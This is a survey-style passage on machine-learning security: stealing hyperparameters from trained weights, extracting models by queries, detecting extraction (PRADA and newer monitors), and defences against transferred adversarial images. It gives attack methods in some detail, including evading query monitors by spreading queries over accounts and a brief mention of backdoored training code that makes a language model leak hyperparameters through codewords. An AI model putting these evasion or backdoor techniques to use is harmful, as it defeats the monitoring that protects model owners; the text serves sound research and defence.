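L is the loss on the training data X with labels y, and R is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights w. The L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and the L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. If λ is too small, the model may fit accidental details of the training data. If λ is too large, the weights stay so small that the model fits the data poorly.

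Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They might divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this for every part and every candidate value. Seven candidates would require 35 training runs, so a good value of λ takes a lot of computation to find and can be commercially valuable.

### Solving for λ

Training aims for a minimum of the objective, where the gradient with respect to the weights is zero:

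$$b + \lambda a = 0, \qquad b = \nabla_w L(X, y, w), \qquad a = \nabla_w R(w)$$

An attacker who has the data and the weights, and knows the formulas for L and R, can compute a and b, which leaves λ as the only unknown.

Ridge regression, which combines squared error with an L2 penalty, gives a simple example. Suppose the model has one weight and predicts y as w times x. The training data are x = (1, 2) and y = (2, 3), and the developer has chosen λ = 3. Training minimises

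$$(2 - w)^2 + (3 - 2w)^2 + 3w^2$$

The gradient is 16w − 16, which is zero at the trained weight, w = 1. The attacker does not know that λ is 3, so they write the gradient as −16 + 10w + 2λw. At w = 1, this is −6 + 2λ, which is zero only if λ = 3.

A model with many weights gives one equation per weight, all with the same unknown λ. Training usually stops slightly short of the exact minimum, so the equations disagree a little. Wang and Gong combine them by least squares:

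$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{a^{T} b}{a^{T} a}$$

If a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, −6.2), the first equation gives 3 for the hyperparameter and the second gives 3.1. Least squares gives 3.08, because the second equation has the larger entry in a and so counts for more. Where the objective has no gradient, as with an L1 penalty on a weight of exactly zero, the attack leaves out that equation, and it can still estimate the hyperparameter if at least one usable equation remains.

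Wang and Gong proved that the estimate of λ is exact if the weights are at an exact minimum. If the weights are slightly off, the error is roughly proportional to the deviation. In the ridge example, the estimate is 8/w − 5, so a weight of 1.01 instead of 1 gives 2.92 instead of 3.

### What the attacker must know

The attack requires the training data, the learning algorithm and the weights. If the weights are hidden, the attacker must first steal them by querying the model.

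These assumptions suit the attacker Wang and Gong had in mind, a customer of an online machine-learning service. The customer uploads their own data and picks a publicly documented algorithm, and the service finds λ without disclosing it. Someone attacking another organisation's model would often have neither the data nor a full description of the algorithm.

The attack fails if the algorithm is unknown. Two algorithms, each with its own λ, could produce identical weights from the same data, and nobody could then tell from the weights which algorithm the developer had used.

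### Tests on known algorithms

Wang and Gong tested fourteen algorithms. The table includes kernel versions, which map the data into a space with more dimensions so that a linear method can fit curved patterns.

| Algorithms | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, kernel ridge regression | squared error | L2 |
| LASSO regression | squared error | L1 |
| Elastic net regression | squared error | L1 and L2, each with its own λ |
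| Logistic regression, with and without kernels | cross-entropy | L1 or L2 |
| Support vector machines, with and without kernels | hinge or squared hinge | L2 |
| Neural networks with one hidden layer | squared error or cross-entropy | L2 |

They used six public datasets of 100 to 45,210 examples each, and values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. The estimates were accurate for every algorithm, and within 0.01% of the true value for the regression methods. The two ridge methods gave the smallest errors because a formula gives their exact minimum, while the other algorithms only approach theirs. The attack also remained accurate when Wang and Gong first had to steal the weights.

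The neural networks were far smaller than the ImageNet classifiers used in research on transfer attacks.

### The Amazon experiment

Wang and Gong then used the attack to train a model cheaply on Amazon Machine Learning, which did not disclose weights or hyperparameters. The model was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, trained on half of a set of bank records and tested on the other half. SigOpt, an outside tuning service, chose λ.

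Wang and Gong first trained a model on 3% of the training data and sent it 200 queries. Each confidence score from a logistic regression gives a linear equation in the weights, so they could solve for the weights and then for λ. Finally, they trained on all the training data with the stolen λ, so they didn't have to search for it on the full set. The table compares this with two ordinary approaches.

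| Method | Data used to find λ | Data used for the final weights | Cost | Relative difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% | $1.02 | baseline |
| Training on a sample | 15% | 15% | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Stealing λ, then retraining | 3% | 100% | $0.16 | 0.92% |

The percentages in the last column compare the accuracy of the final models and do not measure the error in λ. If the baseline model were 90% accurate, they would correspond to gaps of about 4.6 and 0.8 percentage points.

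The method works only if a small sample is enough to find a good λ. In a simulation with ridge regression on a larger set of features, 3% of the data was enough to match ordinary training while using about an eighth of the computation.

### Rounding as a defence

Since errors in the weights cause errors in λ, a service could round the weights before releasing them. Wang and Gong tried rounding to between one and five decimal places. Even at one decimal, the models' test performance changed by less than 2%.

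How well rounding hides λ depends on the algorithm. In the ridge example with λ = 100, the trained weight is about 0.076, and rounding it to 0.1 changes the attacker's estimate of λ to 75. With λ = 4, the weight is about 0.889, and rounding it to 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.89. Rounding therefore hides λ better when the weights are small, as they often are with an L2 penalty.

With an L1 penalty, the entries of a are only the signs of the weights, and rounding doesn't change a sign unless the weight becomes zero. For LASSO, the error in λ stayed below about 0.1% even with weights rounded to one decimal. Rounding protected λ better with cross-entropy or squared hinge loss than with ordinary hinge loss.

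Rounding also did not stop customers from saving money. In a simulation with a support vector machine on the bank data, stealing λ from a 1% sample without rounding cut computation by a factor of about 15. With rounded weights, Wang and Gong needed a 10% sample to get a similarly accurate model, but the process was still six times faster than ordinary training. They suggested adding noise to the training objective as another defence but did not test it.

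### What this means for transfer attacks

An attacker who has the target's exact weights doesn't need a surrogate. In a transfer attack, a stolen λ would be useful mainly against a different model that the same developer trained with the same λ but kept hidden.

The method would also be harder to use on the networks in this field. Developers often stop training a deep network before it reaches a minimum, which makes the equations less accurate. Adversarial training includes attacked images in the loss, so the attacker would need to know how the developer made them. The learning rate does not appear in the objective, so setting the gradient to zero cannot reveal it.

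Such settings can still affect transfer. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, then attacked them with a budget of 8/255, using ten surrogates with default settings. At the default learning rate of 0.1, almost no image kept its predicted label under attack. At 0.0001, 48% did, although accuracy on clean images fell from 95% to 83%. Lowering λ, usually called weight decay in deep learning, also reduced transfer, but by less. On ImageNet, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the share of unchanged labels only from 11% to 20%, and clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%.

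The low learning rate made the CIFAR-10 network less robust to the query attack Square, lowering the share of unchanged labels from 26% to 13%. Zimmer and Karame attribute the network's resistance to transfer attacks to a less smooth loss, whose gradients point in different directions from the surrogates'. A developer relying on this resistance would have reason to hide the learning rate, but Zimmer and Karame did not test whether an attacker who knew it could build a better surrogate. Copying the target's settings may not be the attacker's best choice anyway, since Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found that attacks built on simpler surrogates usually transfer better.

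### Inferring the training details of deep networks

Researchers now use the term "hyperparameter stealing" more broadly than Wang and Gong did. The survey *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (2021) includes attacks that infer a network's architecture, learning rate or batch size (the number of examples in each training step). These attacks need different methods from Wang and Gong's.

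Oh et al. (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, treated the problem as classification. They trained thousands of small networks on MNIST with different settings, sent each one the same images, and trained another model to predict the settings from the outputs. The table shows this model's accuracy, in percent, on new networks after 100 queries. The average covers twelve attributes, most of them architectural.

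| Information used | Optimiser | Batch size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 34.9 |
| Top label only | 36.1 | 35.3 | 39.5 |
| All class probabilities | 71.8 | 50.4 | 73.4 |
| All class outputs, with specially designed queries | 79.3 | 54.3 | 80.1 |

Returning only the top label hid most of the information. Networks that classify well mostly agree on the top label, so that label reveals little about how they differ.

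Oh and colleagues also tested whether such information helps a transfer attack. From 100 queries, they identified which of five architecture families an ImageNet network belonged to with 90.4% accuracy. They then made adversarial examples on surrogate networks from the predicted family. The target mislabelled 85.7% of these examples, compared with 82.2% when the surrogates came from several families. Knowing the family for certain raised the rate only to 86.2%. These rates include images that the targets would have mislabelled without an attack, but the comparison suggests that learning the family helped only slightly.

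Their twelve attributes did not include adversarial training, which mattered much more to the choice of surrogate in the experiments of Djilani and colleagues. An attacker who can query the target might have a simpler way to find out whether it was adversarially trained, which is to send it a few adversarial examples from an ordinary surrogate and a few from a robust one.

Oh and colleagues' method also required the target's training data. *DREAM* (2023) removes this requirement by looking for patterns in the outputs that hold across different kinds of training data. The later version, *DREAM* (2024), still uses data that shares some labels with the target's.

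Other attackers measure the hardware. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recorded electromagnetic signals from a Google Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running neural networks. Their attack recovers each layer's type, size and activation function, with a reported accuracy of 99.91%. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses power readings and timing. These methods mainly reveal a network's architecture, which would help an attacker choose a surrogate, but they require physical measurements of the device.

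Language models also leak architectural details through their outputs. Earlier attacks used a model's logits to find its hidden dimension, the length of its internal vectors. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) introduces NightVision, which estimates the hidden dimension, the number of layers and the number of parameters through an interface as restricted as those of current frontier models.

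Attackers can also infer a network's architecture and some training hyperparameters from published graphs of its training loss, according to *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026). *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes malicious code in the training infrastructure that makes a language model reveal its hyperparameters as innocuous-looking codewords in response to certain prompts. This attack requires compromising the training system first, whereas Oh and colleagues needed only the target's answers to queries.

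## Model extraction and its detection: Juuti and colleagues

Oh and colleagues used a target model's outputs to work out how its developer had built it. In model extraction, the attacker uses the outputs to train a surrogate that copies the target. The copy can replace a paid service or supply gradients for a transfer attack. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) lists three common measures of success: the copy's accuracy, its agreement with the target (often called fidelity), and how well adversarial examples made on the copy transfer to the target.

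In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) developed stronger extraction attacks and a method for detecting them. They also tested momentum on an extracted surrogate and found that it did not always help.

### Papernot's method

Juuti and colleagues started from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). An attacker may have only a few suitable images, and surrogates trained on the target's labels for random noise learned nothing useful. Papernot and colleagues therefore began with a small set of real images, such as ten of each digit, and used the surrogate to generate more. In each round, the attacker trains the surrogate on all the images labelled so far, makes a new image from each of them, and queries the target for the new images' labels. Juuti and colleagues describe making each new image as an FGSM step on the surrogate, with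 the target's label in place of the correct one.

The step moves the image towards a boundary between two of the surrogate's classes. If the surrogate now classifies the image as an 8 but the target still classifies it as a 3, retraining shifts the surrogate's boundary closer to the target's. The number of images doubles each round, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten.

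Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them. Their surrogate classified only 81.2% of test digits correctly, but the target mislabelled 84.24% of the FGSM images made using the surrogate. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 67.0%, but the target's error rate fell only to 78.72%. A mediocre classifier can therefore still be a useful surrogate for an attack. However, the perturbation budget was about 77/255, nearly five times the 16/255 common on ImageNet.

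### Better training and better queries

Juuti and colleagues extracted a digit classifier trained on MNIST and a traffic-sign classifier trained on GTSRB, a set of German road signs in 43 classes. The target models classified 98% and 95% of test images correctly, respectively. The attacker knew the target's architecture and had ten seed images per class. Adversarial perturbations were limited to 64/255.

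Papernot and colleagues used a fixed learning rate and ten passes through the data per round. Juuti and colleagues instead chose the learning rate and number of passes by five-part cross-validation on the seed images. They tried 30 combinations, which took 150 training runs but no extra queries, because the target had already labelled the seeds. They also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce overfitting.

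Their second change was to the synthetic images. Repeated steps away from an image's current label tend to lead to the same nearby boundary, so after a few rounds the new images start to overlap and add little information. Juuti and colleagues instead picked a random wrong class for each new image and moved towards it with I-FGSM. They found that larger steps, of 64/255 instead of 25.5/255, improved transfer further.

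The table adds these changes one at a time. It gives success rates for targeted transfer, in percent, after about 100,000 queries.

| Extraction method | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot's method | 10.6 | 41.1 |
| With cross-validated training and dropout | 28.3 | 59.3 |
| With steps towards random classes as well | 32.6 | 76.3 |
| With larger steps as well | 39.3 | 84.8 |

Better training accounted for well over half of the total gain on digits, but on traffic signs it helped about as much as the random classes did. Non-targeted transfer rose from 56.2% to 87.7% on digits and was already close to 100% on traffic signs.

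#### A closer copy can be a worse surrogate

Juuti and colleagues also tried making new traffic-sign images by randomly changing the colours. This produced the closest copy, with an agreement score of 62.5%, compared with 47.6% for their gradient-based method. But its targeted transfer rate was only 27.5%, compared with 84.8% for the gradient-based method, probably because gradient steps put many of the queries near the boundaries between classes, which an adversarial example has to cross.

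Agreement on ordinary images can also hide differences in how two models fail. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, extracted three CIFAR-10 classifiers using 45,000 queries and surrogates with the same architectures. The surrogates reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. Since a successful adversarial example is a mistake by the target, a high agreement score may be a poor predictor of transfer. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, found that surrogates with nearly equal agreement could differ considerably in other respects, such as how fairly they treated different groups.

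### Momentum on an extracted surrogate

Juuti and colleagues compared attacks on a surrogate digit classifier that they had extracted with Papernot's original method. The iterative attacks took 11 steps. The table gives average success rates against the target model over ten sets of seed images, with standard deviations, and the average L2 norm of the non-targeted perturbations.

| Attack | Non-targeted (%) | Targeted (%) | L2 length |
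|---|---|---|---|
| Random change | 7.5 ± 2.7 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 10.3 |
| FGSM | 24.4 ± 5.9 | 8.3 ± 2.0 | 9.2 |
| I-FGSM | 57.4 ± 7.1 | 12.2 ± 2.3 | 9.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 ± 8.4 | 17.0 ± 4.3 | 8.5 |

Momentum lowered non-targeted transfer by about 17 percentage points and raised targeted transfer by about 5. With ten runs and these standard deviations, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. I-FGSM also did more than twice as well as FGSM, whereas on ImageNet it had usually transferred worse than FGSM from a single surrogate.

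Juuti and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Extraction may remove much of the problem that momentum addresses. On ImageNet, I-FGSM tends to find errors that only the surrogate makes. The extracted surrogate had the target's architecture and was trained on the target's labels for about 100,000 images, many made by following the surrogate's gradients. Its errors may therefore have been more like the target's. If so, following the current gradient closely would help the attack, and momentum steps that go against it would waste part of the budget.

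The length of the changes may also matter. Momentum was expected to make the total change longer on ImageNet, but on digit images MI-FGSM's changes were the shortest. Most pixels in a digit image are already black, so trying to darken them has no effect, and momentum could make the attack keep trying for more steps. Length alone is not enough, since random changes were the longest and rarely worked.

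Neither idea explains why momentum helped targeted attacks. Reaching one particular class may require a longer, more consistent path than leaving the current class, which would favour momentum's steadier steps. These explanations are all conjecture. Comparing I-FGSM and MI-FGSM on an extracted surrogate and an independently trained one, with the same architecture and target, would show whether extraction itself makes the difference.

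### What secrecy protects

To make extraction harder, a developer can hide the training settings, the architecture or the class probabilities, but hiding some of these protects the model much more than hiding others.

Hiding the learning rate and the number of training passes did not help protect the target model, because surrogates with cross-validated settings did as well as or better than those with the target's own settings.

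Hiding the architecture protected the digit classifier much better. Juuti and colleagues built five networks with one to five layers and used each as a surrogate for each of the others. Non-targeted transfer was lower than with a matching surrogate in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs. The drop was under 1% of the matching surrogate's success rate in two of those pairs and 25% to 85% in the other 17. Against the two-layer target, for example, a matching surrogate succeeded on 64.6% of images and a one-layer surrogate on about 19%.

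When Papernot and colleagues compared nine surrogate architectures, transfer ranged from 43% to 76% and was highest for the one that matched the target, though they concluded that architecture made little difference. The two studies agree that a matching architecture is best and disagree mainly about how much it matters. On ImageNet, Oh and colleagues gained only a few percentage points from knowing the target's architecture family, so the large losses on MNIST may not carry over to bigger networks.

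Matching the target's architecture matters less if the attacker only wants a working copy. Juuti and colleagues found that a surrogate at least as complex as the target usually agreed with it well enough. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest choosing the architecture to suit the available data instead. With 1,000 queries, a ResNet-18 copied one of their ResNet-34 targets slightly better than another ResNet-34 did (82.7% agreement against 81.8%), but with 45,000 queries the ResNet-34 did better (96.8% against 95.4%).

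Returning only the top label, without probabilities, partly protected against transfer. With 50 seed images per class and no synthetic ones, this lowered non-targeted transfer on digits from 65% to 48%. Targeted transfer fell from 20% to 16% on digits and from 35% to 25% on traffic signs. Agreement between the copy and the original model changed by at most three points, so hiding probabilities does little to stop someone from copying the service.

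### Extracting adversarially trained models

Juuti and colleagues' targets were small networks without adversarial training, so their results do not show how well extraction works against robust models. Papernot and colleagues had earlier tried a version of extraction against MNIST models with single-step adversarial training. The table compares the success rates on the target, in percent, of FGSM examples made on the target and examples made on an extracted surrogate.

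| Training budget | Attack budget | Made on the target | Made on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38/255 | 77/255 | 10.1 | 38.5 |
| 38/255 | 102/255 | 43.3 | 71.3 |
| 77/255 | 77/255 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 77/255 | 102/255 | 29.6 | 10.3 |

With the smaller training budget, adversarial examples made on the surrogate fooled the target much more often than examples made on the target itself, a sign of gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues later found on ImageNet. The black-box attack mostly failed with the larger training budget, but these were all one-step attacks, and a stronger iterative attack might have succeeded more often.

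#### Whether robust training makes copying easier

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that adversarially trained models could be easier to copy. They queried house-number classifiers with unrelated ImageNet photographs and trained surrogates on the returned probabilities. After 15,000 queries, agreement between surrogate and target was 57.5% for an ordinary target and up to 65.8% for adversarially trained ones. After 50,000 queries, the figures were closer, at 84.8% and 87.4%. The surrogates also inherited some of the targets' robustness.

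Khaled and colleagues generated adversarial examples in advance, added them to the dataset and retrained the network, whereas the method of Mądry and colleagues generates them against the current weights throughout training. Khaled and colleagues' result may therefore not apply to networks with standard multi-step training.

*RADEP* (2025) reports a small effect in the opposite direction. For one extraction attack, adversarial training of the target lowered the copy's accuracy in six of seven comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, and raised it by 1.1 points in the other. Adversarial training often makes the target itself less accurate, and the copy learns from the target's mistakes, which could explain part of the drop.

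#### Copying the robustness

Djilani and colleagues found that an ordinary surrogate is a poor choice against a robust target, so an attacker would want a copy that is robust too. *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* made obtaining a robust copy a separate goal, called robustness extraction. Its method queries the target with images for which the surrogate gives every class about the same probability.

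Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, argue that this pushes images towards the few places where all the classes meet and misses most of the boundaries between pairs of classes. They instead raise the entropy of the surrogate's prediction:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(x_t)\big), \qquad H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

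Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability the surrogate assigns to class k. The entropy H is high when the surrogate spreads probability across classes. An image can end up between a cat and a dog without resembling a lorry. The target then labels the image, and the surrogate trains on that label.

Their attacker has no real images and sees only the target's top label. A second network generates the starting images, guided by the current surrogate. The main target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the multi-step method of Mądry and colleagues. It classified 82.6% of clean images correctly and 47.9% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The surrogate reached 77.9% and 39.5%. Simply running adversarial training on the stolen labels reached only 36.2% and 11.4%.

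Yuan and colleagues then used the copy as a surrogate in a transfer attack. The table gives success rates on the target, in percent, for a 20-step PGD attack without momentum. DFMS-HL is an earlier extraction method designed to copy only accuracy.

| Model used to make the examples | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 13.5 | 31.3 | 49.0 |
| Copy extracted by Yuan and colleagues | 10.5 | 24.6 | 39.3 |
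| Separate robust network trained on the target's data | 10.3 | 24.3 | 40.4 |
| Copy extracted with DFMS-HL | 6.1 | 14.5 | 23.9 |

Attacks transferred from the extracted robust copy succeeded nearly four fifths as often as white-box attacks at every budget. The white-box success rates match the percentage-point drop in the target's accuracy. Among images that the target classified correctly before the attack, the success rates at 8/255 are about 30% for attacks from the copy and 38% for the white-box attack.

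This is strong evidence that an attacker can recover much of the transfer lost to multi-step adversarial training, at least on small images. But the separate robust network did just as well without querying the target, so extraction is mainly useful to an attacker who lacks data like the target's. Extraction also used 38.4 million queries, or 768 for every image in CIFAR-10's training set. Halving the queries lowered the copy's robust accuracy by three to five points.

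### How PRADA detects extraction

Most extraction attacks need many queries, and Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to detect them from the distances between the images one client submits. Distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and they expected distances between ordinary queries to do the same. An extraction attack makes new images by moving old ones a fixed distance. If every pixel value in a 28 by 28 digit image changes by a tenth of the full range, the new image lies exactly 2.8 from the old one in L2 distance. Thousands of such queries produce a spike in the distribution.

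For each new query, the detector looks up the label that the target gave it and measures the distance to the nearest stored query with the same label. It adds this distance to a list. To save memory, it stores the image itself only if the distance exceeds a threshold, which is the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for stored images in that class. Once the list contains more than 100 distances, the detector removes those more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test for normality:

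$$W = \frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

The values $d_{(i)}$ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ are derived from the expected values of a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 if the distances are normally distributed and lower otherwise. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ, which the model's owner chooses by observing ordinary traffic.

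#### Speed and false alarms

Juuti and colleagues tested the detector on Papernot's method, their own two methods and a 2016 method that starts from random noise. They also simulated 30 ordinary clients, each sending 6,000 images, and measured the share of 50-query blocks that contained at least one false alarm. The table gives the number of queries each attack made before detection.

| Target and threshold | False alarms | Random noise | Papernot | Random classes | Random colours |
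|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1%, without photo sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The attacks other than the noise-based one began with real seed images and switched to synthetic ones after 100 queries for digits and 430 for traffic signs. PRADA usually detected them soon after the switch. The noise-based attack took longer to detect, but it was also ineffective: even after 100,000 queries, its targeted adversarial examples transferred only about 1% to 2% of the time.

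The attack with random classes was also the most effective on traffic signs, and PRADA missed it at the two lower thresholds because the attack's large steps happened to produce distances like those between ordinary photographs. Raising δ to 0.94 let PRADA detect the attack but caused many false alarms in a simulation of a car repeatedly photographing the same sign as it approached. Such photographs are very similar, so the distances between them also deviate from a bell curve.

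Early detection does not always prevent harm. When PRADA detected the attacks on traffic signs, a surrogate trained only on the seed images had a targeted success rate of 16.9%, far below the final 84.8%. But the non-targeted transfer rate was already 91% with five ordinary labelled photographs per class, or 215 queries, which the attacker sent before making any synthetic images for PRADA to detect.

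After an alarm, the owner can block the client or return the second or third most likely class, which would make the surrogate less accurate. PRADA tests each client separately and uses only the distances between queries, so an attacker can avoid detection by dividing queries among accounts or imitating ordinary traffic.

### Newer detectors and altered answers

More recent detectors compare queries with known ordinary traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies PRADA's idea to language models. Its detector turns each prompt into a vector that represents the prompt's meaning, then measures how far a batch deviates from past ordinary prompts. A batch can contain queries from both attackers and ordinary users.

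*Model-Guardian* (2025) focuses on attackers of image models who, like those in Yuan and colleagues' work, must generate their own queries. It trains detectors on gradients computed from the queries and gives suspected attackers altered predictions.

Other defences alter the model's answers without first identifying an attacker. *ADS-C* (2026) keeps the top label but alters the rest of the answer. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the copy's agreement with the target from 83% to 52%. It would not affect an attacker who trains only on top labels, although the results of Juuti and colleagues suggest that such an attacker's adversarial examples would transfer less well.

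Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied attackers who spread queries to a chat model over thousands of accounts, when the provider can compare only what the accounts ask. Groups of ordinary users also ask similar questions, so the provider can recognise an extraction campaign only if it stands out more than the most unusual of those groups. In tests on real conversations, a monitor that compared accounts detected simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. One version of the monitor detected campaigns padded with natural text in 50% to 96% of weeks. Some campaigns evaded every detector, but the models trained on their answers had at most 42% of the capability that a detectable campaign achieved.

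## Defences built against transferred examples

A model's owner can keep the weights secret and watch for suspicious queries, as PRADA does, but neither measure stops adversarial images made on a different model. Several defences therefore try to make such images harmless, either by altering every input before classification or by training on adversarial examples from other models. Most did well against the transfer attacks their developers tried, but many did much worse against stronger attacks or better surrogates.

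### Removing the changes with a trained denoiser

The team behind MI-FGSM also won the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS competition. Their entry, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), uses a neural network to remove adversarial changes before the image reaches the classifier. As the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues describes, the team took 20,000 ImageNet training photographs and attacked them on many networks, using methods that included FGSM and I-FGSM. The denoiser D then learned to predict the change, so that subtracting it restores the image:

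$$\hat x = x' - D(x'), \qquad L = \|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Here $f_l$ is the output of a classifier's last convolutional layer or its logits. The denoiser is trained so that the classifier responds to the cleaned image as it does to the original. The team found that this worked better than comparing pixels. A likely reason is that small errors left in thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the classifier's output, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

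The denoiser learns from particular attacks, so it is not guaranteed to remove the changes made by other attacks. *MAPE*, a defence from 2026, also aims to remove transferred changes, which in its case come from several sources.

### Random resizing and padding

The runner-up in the contest, a team led by Cihang Xie, randomly changed the size and position of each image without altering the classifier. They enlarged each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 310 and 330 pixels, then padded it with black pixels to a width of 331. An image enlarged to 310 pixels can sit in 22 positions in each direction, or 484 in total. The defence averaged the classifier's predictions over 30 random versions of each image.

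The team reasoned that iterative attacks fit their perturbations closely to the surrogate model, so slightly shifting or resizing the image might disrupt the perturbation. They used the ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 as the classifier. Randomly shifting and resizing its input images raised its average accuracy in the contest from 77.3% to 92.4%.

An attacker can respond by choosing changes that still work after resizing and padding. Xie and others soon built these operations into an attack, DIM. In the competition report, the team wrote that attackers who knew about the random layers still could not break the defence completely. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) reports that a later white-box attack did break it.

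Yerkebulan Berdibekov came fourth with an even simpler method, a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of a two-by-two window. The filter made almost no difference to ordinary networks but worked well in front of a group of adversarially trained ones.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

The contest ranked defences by their average accuracy over all attacks. The organisers later computed each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack. The table gives both figures in percent.

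| Rank | Defence | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HGD | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 4 | Median filter | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 24 | Entry by Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 alone | 77.3 | 1.9 |

HGD won even though one attack made it misclassify 88% of images. Rafael Moraes's entry came 24th, but no attack reduced its accuracy below 53.6%, the highest worst-case accuracy of all 107 defences.

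Such failures barely change the average because it covers so many attacks (145, judging from the raw scores). HGD failed almost completely against its worst attack, but this lowered its average only from 95.9% to 95.3%. The average also includes targeted attacks, which rarely transferred. A real attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the worst-case figure is the better guide to security, although it too covers only the attacks that people submitted.

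### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here f is the underlying classifier, which developers usually train on noisy images, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Unlike the defences above, smoothing comes with a proof. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change with an L2 length below R can alter the result:

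$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. A budget of 16/255 on a 224 by 224 colour image allows changes with an L2 length of up to 24.3. The guarantee therefore covers only a tiny part of the changes a transfer attack can make within that budget, and any protection beyond it has to be shown by experiment.

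### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise step by step. DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), uses one to clean images. It first adds noise to the input:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x' + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

It then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise level t determines how small $\bar\alpha_t$ is. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the pixel values are multiplied by 0.8 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Diffusion models usually use pixel values from −1 to 1, so an adversarial change of 16/255 on a 0-to-1 scale becomes about 0.13, or 0.10 after the multiplication. The noise is then about six times as large as the change. The noise must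 be strong enough to disrupt the adversarial pattern without destroying details that the classifier needs.

DiffPure does not need examples of attacks for training, but it needs a diffusion model suited to the images. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that, with a purifier trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 89.45% on CIFAR-10 to 69.0% on CIFAR-100. Some of that drop may be because 100 classes are harder to tell apart than 10. Purification is also slow, which *Keep It Real* (2025) calls a major drawback.

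#### Better white-box tests

DiffPure's measured robustness has fallen as white-box tests have improved. A full test needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which can require more memory than is available. *ADBM* (2024) lists DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 71.29% in the original paper, 51.13% in a 2023 re-test, and 45.83% under a still stronger attack. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also describes purification defences as particularly vulnerable when the attacker computes gradients accurately.

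#### Better surrogates

The original DiffPure paper also included a transfer test, which ran AutoAttack on the bare classifier and passed the resulting images to the full system. The system resisted these images much better than it resisted attacks designed for DiffPure. The surrogate had no purifier, so the attack was not optimised to find changes that survive purification.

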